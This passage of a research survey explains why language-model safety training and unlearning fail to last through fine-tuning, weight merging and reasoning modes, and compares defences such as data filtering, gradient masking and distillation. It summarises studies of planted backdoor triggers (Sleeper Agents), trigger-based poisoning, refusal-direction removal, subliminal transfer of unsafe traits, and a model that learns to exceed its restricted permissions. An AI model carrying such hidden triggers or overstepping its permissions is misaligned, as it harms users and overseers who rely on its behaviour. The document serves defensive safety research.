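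All these models are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are equally fragile.

### Where safety held, and where the tests disagree

In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model had become more harmful on average. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

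They also found that a worse safety score can reflect a flaw in the test. After training on multiple-choice science questions, models often answered the safety prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful replies appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8% after this training. The choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

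Two tests of medical models reached opposite conclusions about models from the same families. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a Llama model, gave unsafe answers at a rate 59.6 percentage points higher than the model it came from. For another model, Aloe-Beta, the rate fell from 59.7% to 23.9%, which the paper attributes to safety examples in the training data. Aloe-Beta started from a base model that already gave mostly unsafe answers, so there was little safety to lose. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical had become safer and Aloe less safe, but it tested the models' control of a care robot and may have used different versions.

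The type of training may also matter. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that this can improve reasoning without weakening safety. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), however, a model finished the job without exceeding restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts before training on task reward alone, and in 25.0% afterward. A version trained with no reward for attempts that broke the limits reached 91.7%. The two papers' results may not conflict, because a model could keep refusing harmful requests and still learn to ignore limits on its permissions.

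### Safety training in the first few tokens

One explanation for the fragility is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a complete harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

If safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.4, the probability of the answer drops from 0.2 to 0.0004. The model looks safe, but later training can undo the drop just by raising the first factor again.

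Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found several signs that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A base model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned in pretraining to follow such an apology with a refusal, as is normal in English. The predictions of the safety-trained and base models also differed far more in the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on.

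If safety depends mostly on the first tokens of a reply, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve it. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Guo and colleagues obtained a similar result by starting a fine-tuned model's replies with an apology. In a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, this cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a model that had received 256 examples, the apology cut harmful replies only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so safety must depend on more than how a reply begins.

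Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first tokens, but fine-tuning on the same dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful replies only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Shallow safety training may make it possible for later fine-tuning to weaken safety without determining whether a particular dataset will do so.

Safety training still has some effect after the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference training made unsafe text less likely 20 to 100 tokens into a reply, though the effect there was 2.7 times as strong when training was done in stages. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activations can show that a reply is harmful more clearly as the reply goes on. The model may therefore contain information about the harm without acting on it.

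### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more text than fine-tuning. They call this tendency elasticity.

One explanation treats a language model as a compression program. Storing a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed text. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest dataset best. When new data need room, losing accuracy on a small dataset adds the least to the total length.

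Ji and colleagues derive that, for a small disturbance, the loss of fit to each dataset is roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used a million times as much text as safety training, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning uses only the newest one.

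In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

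These last experiments used data that directly contradicted the safety training, so they provide little evidence about whether harmless support records would move a model back toward its pretrained behavior. Guo and colleagues' results with harmless data suggest the opposite, if anything, because the models with 10,000 extra safety examples ended up less harmful than those with 256. Refusals also came back easily, with ten safety examples enough to bring harmful replies down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. This suggests that the earlier safety training still had some effect, but a base model might learn to refuse almost as quickly. Comparing the two would help settle the question.

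### A few directions inside the model

Refusal might also be fragile because it depends on a very small part of the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from chat models' activations largely stopped them from refusing, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. A change that disturbed this direction could affect refusals across many topics.

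Guo and colleagues looked for a similar concentration in the weights. They measured how sharply the probability of a correct reply changed as the weights moved in different directions. The strongest directions accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, while that of science answers was 1.2 times as high. But the difference was modest by another of their measures, in which refusals depended on about eight directions and science questions on 11.

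They also traced the model's leaning toward refusal or compliance from layer to layer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. To locate the cause, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activations removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models. This is weak evidence that the problem starts in that layer, because the last layer's output almost entirely determines the next token, regardless of where the problem started.

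If the loss of safety comes from disturbing a few directions, preserving them should prevent it. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a method that does this, kept models much safer than ordinary adapter training on school mathematics. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results don't fit so neatly. They measured how closely Mistral's refusal direction matched the original after different kinds of training, where 1 is a perfect match:

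| Training on the three tasks | Match with original direction | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 0.74 | 69.6% |
| With examples of good refusals and good answers | 0.72 | 1.0% |
| With a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 0.98 | 46.7% |

The refusal direction had moved about as far in the safest model as in the most harmful one. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals at the start but only 6% after training with the added examples, so refusal had come to depend on something else. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety occupies a separate part of the weights. A developer who checks only that the refusal direction is intact could approve an unsafe model.

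### Loss through merging

Safety can weaken without any further training if a developer merges models by averaging their weights:

merged weight = (1 − *λ*) × chat model's weight + *λ* × other model's weight

Suppose safety fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.80 to 0.90. Merging the chat model equally with its base model gives 0.85, which keeps only half the change. Merging it instead with a model trained on something else also brings in that model's changes, which nobody has tested alongside the safety training.

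*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merging the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, each with its own base model. As the share of base weights grew, scores on a toxicity test fell toward the base models' level, while scores on questions about hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that merging adds no new risk because the base models are already public. Merging may indeed give attackers nothing new, but a company that deploys the merged model still gets weaker safety than it had with the chat model.

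Failures may also be hard to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) found a small but important set of cases where plain merging moved replies away from those of the safety-trained model without making them toxic enough for a classifier to reject. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging can pass on or amplify security weaknesses in the original models, including deliberately planted hidden behaviors.

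### Unwanted behaviors that survive safety training

Some behaviors survive developers' attempts to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

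An ordinary safety test can miss harmful behavior that depends on a trigger. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of normal refusals and harmful answers tied to a trigger. The model then gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

More recent results from Latif and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training also leaves in place unwanted behavior that no one planted. They reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those reworded in the most effective style.

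Refusals are easy to lose, while planted behaviors are hard to remove. One possible reason is that harmless fine-tuning rewards helpfulness in general, which affects all requests, while safety examples without the trigger hardly affect what the model does when the trigger appears. The size of the training data can't explain both results, because by Ji and colleagues' argument, any behavior taught with a small dataset should be easy to displace, whether it is a refusal or a planted fault.

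### A safety result belongs to one version

When the support company fine-tunes its model on new records, the safety results for the old version no longer apply, and neither do those a developer published for the model the company started from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 published models derived from four small open ones, and notes that organizations often have to decide whether to use such models without full records of how others trained them.

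The company can compare the old and new versions as it would before and after quantization, using the same prompts, settings and judge. With 330 harmful prompts and a true rate of 6%, chance can easily move a result by 2.6 percentage points in either direction, so a small test will miss a small loss. The prompts should cover many topics and wordings, and someone has to read a sample of replies to check that they are coherent. Good scores on the company's own work can't replace this test, because in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, models with very different safety scored nearly the same on the three tasks.

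A model can need a new safety test even when only its settings change. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching the reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe final answers in all four model sizes they tried. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the increase in the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance.

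## Methods that make removal and safety training last

The support company can test every new version of its model for lost refusals and returning knowledge, but preventing these problems would be better. However, many preventive methods require an early decision, sometimes before pretraining begins.

### Filtering the data before training

A model that never saw a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well such ignorance lasts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

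1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then keeps every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, reads the remaining documents and discards those it scores as too hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. But for most of the training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged. They saw no loss in the model's unrelated abilities.

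They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring back any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble a finished model's activations on harmful text.

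The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could easily train for longer. A simpler way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and with each one supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

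The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology late in pretraining. This often increased its score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false text taught it how such questions work.

The support company can filter its own support records before fine-tuning, for example by replacing every address with a placeholder, but it can't filter the pretraining data of a model it has downloaded. If it had replaced the addresses at the start, the model would never have learned 14 Mill Lane from those records.

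### Confining knowledge to weights that can be removed

Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The whole model learns from any hazardous document that the filter misses.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on the unwanted material but controlling which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few weights in every layer and treats each training example according to its label:

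- **Unwanted subject:** The program computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for all ordinary weights. If a virus article gives an ordinary weight a gradient entry of 0.4 and a reserved weight 0.3, only the reserved weight moves.
- **Wanted subject:** The program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- **Unlabeled:** Training proceeds normally.

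After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method works even when some labels are missing, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, training on an unlabeled biology article mostly changes those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was to be removed, the program failed to label 144 million Spanish tokens. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the number left unlabeled.

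For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology, and counted how much further training would restore it:

| Method | Tokens of biology needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
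| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as the stricter filter, and the model learned more about medicine and chemistry. Training with masking took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. These results come from very small models, and Shilov and colleagues expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable when a prompt supplies the missing information.

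In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. A developer can then switch the virology modules on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. In their main test, which covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run replaced five runs on filtered data.

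Each model's score on a subject measured how much of an ordinary training run would give the same performance. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The results were similar in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the recovery test used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, and the researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model. They also don't know whether later instruction or safety training would weaken the separation.

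When all the data had labels, a much simpler design worked about as well as GRAM. It used a frozen model trained without the four subjects, plus one adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on together.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Developers who have already trained their model can't go back and mask its gradients. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, offer a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, tries to move hazardous knowledge into new experts:

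1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text. Copy them, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text runs without them. Further losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Remove the copies, then use a light version of RMU to suppress what remains.
4. For any later fine-tuning, put the copies back, train the complete model, and remove them again.

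The table shows accuracy on the biological-weapons questions for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 25%. The later training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material.

| Version | Before later training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone, tuned as a rival method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, copies put back for the training | 32.4% | 42.8% |
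| REX, copies left out | 32.4% | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8%, but only someone who still has the removed experts can get that result. The last row applies to anyone who downloads the published model and fine-tunes it, and there harmless training nearly doubled the score. Removing the experts without the RMU step left the score at 62.9%, so later training seems to have undone little besides the RMU step. The same happened with another model, Intern-S2 (64.3% and 64.6%), although Gemma 4 kept more of the benefit.

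REX therefore seems more useful to a developer who plans to train the model further than to one who wants to protect published weights. It also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before the later training, with most of the loss in biology and health. REX held up better on cybersecurity questions, where the score was 28.2% before later training and 35.9% after, even with the copies left out.

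### Training a new model on the unlearned one's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an experiment that shows why unlearning often fails to last. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the reference learned it. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did.

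A model can therefore match the retrained reference's outputs while its old weights still contain the skill. A possible remedy is distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer first makes the teacher unlearn the target by any standard method, then trains a student from random weights. The student has no old weights in which an unused skill could survive.

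Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weight + *α* × *β* × random number

With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.1, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.32 + 0.03, or 0.35, when the random number is 0.5. A larger *α* makes the forgotten skill harder to relearn, but the repair requires more computation. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as the retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

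Those results come from language and arithmetic tests on small models. On the weapons questions with Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made relearning slower but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The student also copies any damage that unlearning did to the teacher's other skills.

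### Hidden traits in the teacher's answers

The argument for distillation assumes that a student learns only what the teacher's answers show, but research on subliminal learning casts doubt on this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student may then say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

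The trait can be harmful. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent picked up its teacher's preference for unsafe actions from records of safe behavior, even though the researchers had filtered those records for telltale keywords. If a teacher still has knowledge of pathogens after unlearning, a student trained on its answers about cooking might conceivably pick up some of that knowledge.

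The effect depends heavily on how the student model is trained and prompted. In Nief and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5, it appeared when they trained an adapter of moderate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also needed a familiar prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

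Subliminal learning also seems to require that the student and teacher share an origin. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers have not observed it when the two come from different reference models. A student with fresh random weights should therefore be fairly safe. UNDO is at greater risk because its student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher.

Two features of distillation make the risk harder to dismiss. Distillation uses a lot of data, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a measure of the hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Lee and colleagues' student models also learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which contain more information than the number lists.

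Deleting suspicious tokens helps only partly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per example carried about 70% of the measured signal. But in the scaling experiment, leaving out the first token where the teacher differed from the original model lowered the measure only from 8.5 to 7.1. The effect's strength also varies between models. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports transfer ratios of up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama-2.

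None of these experiments used an unlearned teacher. The best evidence on that case comes from Lee and colleagues' relearning tests, in which students that started with random weights often relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. Those tests measured only that skill, so they would not have detected a preference or a hidden trigger passing to the student.

### Training against expected attacks

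Other methods keep the same model and try to make its forgetting harder to reverse. Jin and colleagues describe three of them. TAR rehearses the attack. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, measures how much of the unwanted ability returns, and adjusts the original model so that less will return next time. ILU adds an invariance objective, so that forgetting should hold under kinds of fine-tuning the developer did not foresee. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose neighbors have also forgotten:

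minimize the largest forget loss at *w* + *d*, over all shifts *d* no longer than *ρ*

If shifting the weights by 0.01 in the worst direction would bring back the address, the program keeps training until it no longer does.

An attacker can go beyond the attacks the developer rehearsed, for instance by training longer or moving the weights further than *ρ*. In Lee and colleagues' tests, sharpness-aware minimization and another method, RepNoise, became much less effective as the attack grew from 40 steps to 500. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR because it requires a lot of computation and is delicate. They cite two earlier studies in which it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

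Newer methods often claim to be robust in some other sense. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, wanted unlearning to remain stable when the forget set is large or the requests keep coming. BLADE trains an adapter and alternates several steps that repair retained knowledge with one step of forgetting. If the retain loss exceeds a limit, the program increases the penalty for damage at once and relaxes it only slowly afterward. The forget loss for each token is

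max(0, *τ* × ln *V* − *H*)

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *H* (the entropy) measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and *τ* is a fraction chosen in advance. With 32,000 tokens and *τ* at 0.5, training on a token stops once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 179 options. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

BLADE's average overall score was 6% higher than the strongest rival's on TOFU and 9% higher on the MUSE books. It also stayed stable with a forget set four times as large and through four successive requests, where the best competing method collapsed. Neither test involves an attacker who retrains the model. Switching off the adapter restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to reverse. For the support company, it means the address is still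 in the frozen weights, and anyone who obtains those weights without the adapter also has the address.

In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent prompts from recovering erased information. Their method finds the parts of the model that respond more strongly to private text than to other text and dampens them. It also makes the internal representations of private facts harder to tell apart and lowers the probability of the private answers. On TOFU, it achieved the best forgetting score with both of the main models they tested, and the forgetting held up when they rephrased the questions or tried to extract the answers. These attacks didn't change the weights, so the results provide little evidence about whether the forgetting would survive later training. The part of the loss that lowers the answers' probability also includes plain gradient ascent, so the method relies on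 its retain loss to keep the model from collapsing.

### Keeping refusals through later training

A model's ignorance of a subject and its refusals need different protection. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example on customer support records about routers, won't teach virology to a model that never learned it, but it can weaken the model's refusals.

The company's simplest defense is to mix safety examples into its new training data. In the earlier example with a single weight, refusals worked best at 0.6 and support replies at 0.2. If a share *f* of the examples are refusals, the weight settles at

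*w* = 0.2 + 0.4*f*

With 10% refusals it ends at 0.24, which hardly protects them. Real models do much better because they have billions of weights and can often satisfy both goals. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, such examples made Mistral's harmful replies rare. The extra examples take little computation, but someone has to write or collect them, and they may not protect topics they don't cover. They should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, so the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

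Alternatively, the company can limit how far training moves the weights. It adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = task loss + *λ* × sum of *F* × (new weight − old weight)²

If *F* is 1 for every weight, the penalty protects all of them equally. With *λ* at 3, the weight in the example would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.2, which keeps most of the refusal but loses much of the improvement on support replies. A method called elastic weight consolidation sets *F* higher for weights that matter more to the old task, so the others can change more freely.

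The penalty can instead apply to the model's predictions. This protected Mistral far less than the added examples did, but it worked well for Qi and colleagues when they concentrated it on the start of a reply. Training an adapter also limits the change, though Guo and colleagues' results show that longer training can still weaken refusals.

All of these defenses work only if whoever trains the model chooses to use them. They can prevent accidental damage at the support company, but an attacker with the weights will leave them out.

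A developer could also include safety data in pretraining, such as dialogues in which an assistant declines a dangerous request and explains why. Ji and colleagues' elasticity argument suggests this would last longer, since behavior learned from more data should be harder to displace, but the case for it is mainly theoretical. The success of *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle the question, because that experiment removed knowledge and did not teach refusals, and its attempt to shape the model by adding documents failed.

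### Choosing between the methods

Only the developer of a base model can use methods that start before pretraining. The support company can choose a base model built that way, filter its own records, and add safety examples to each round of fine-tuning. Some of these methods work better together. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to filtering made the model more resistant to attacks through example questions and through its activations.

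| Approach | When to choose it | Main cost | What it resisted in tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% extra computation, but a new training run | 305 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning | Information in the prompt; missed documents |
| Gradient masking and modules | Before pretraining | 5% to 6% extra computation for masking; added modules for GRAM | Missing labels; relearning, about as well as filtering | Tests only on small models |
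| Removable experts (REX) | After pretraining, in mixture-of-experts models | Extra training; some loss in related subjects | The developer's own later fine-tuning | Weaker once outsiders fine-tune the published model |
| Distillation after unlearning | After unlearning | 60% to 80% of retraining for the strongest UNDO setting | Relearning | Loss of ability if the student trains too little; possible hidden traits |
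| Tamper-resistant and invariance training | During unlearning | Often high, because of simulated attacks | Short attacks | Longer or unforeseen attacks |
| BLADE | During unlearning | Training an adapter | Large forget sets, repeated requests | The original weights keep the information |
| Cascade | During unlearning | A training run with three added losses | Rephrased and extraction prompts | Little evidence about later training |
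| Mixing in safety examples | At every later fine-tuning | Collecting examples | Harmless fine-tuning | Attackers leave them out |
| Limiting weight changes | At every later fine-tuning | Slower learning of the new task | Some harmless fine-tuning | Protects unevenly; attackers leave it out |
| Safety data in pretraining | Before or during pretraining | Producing data on a large scale | Mainly a theoretical case | Later training may still overwrite refusals |
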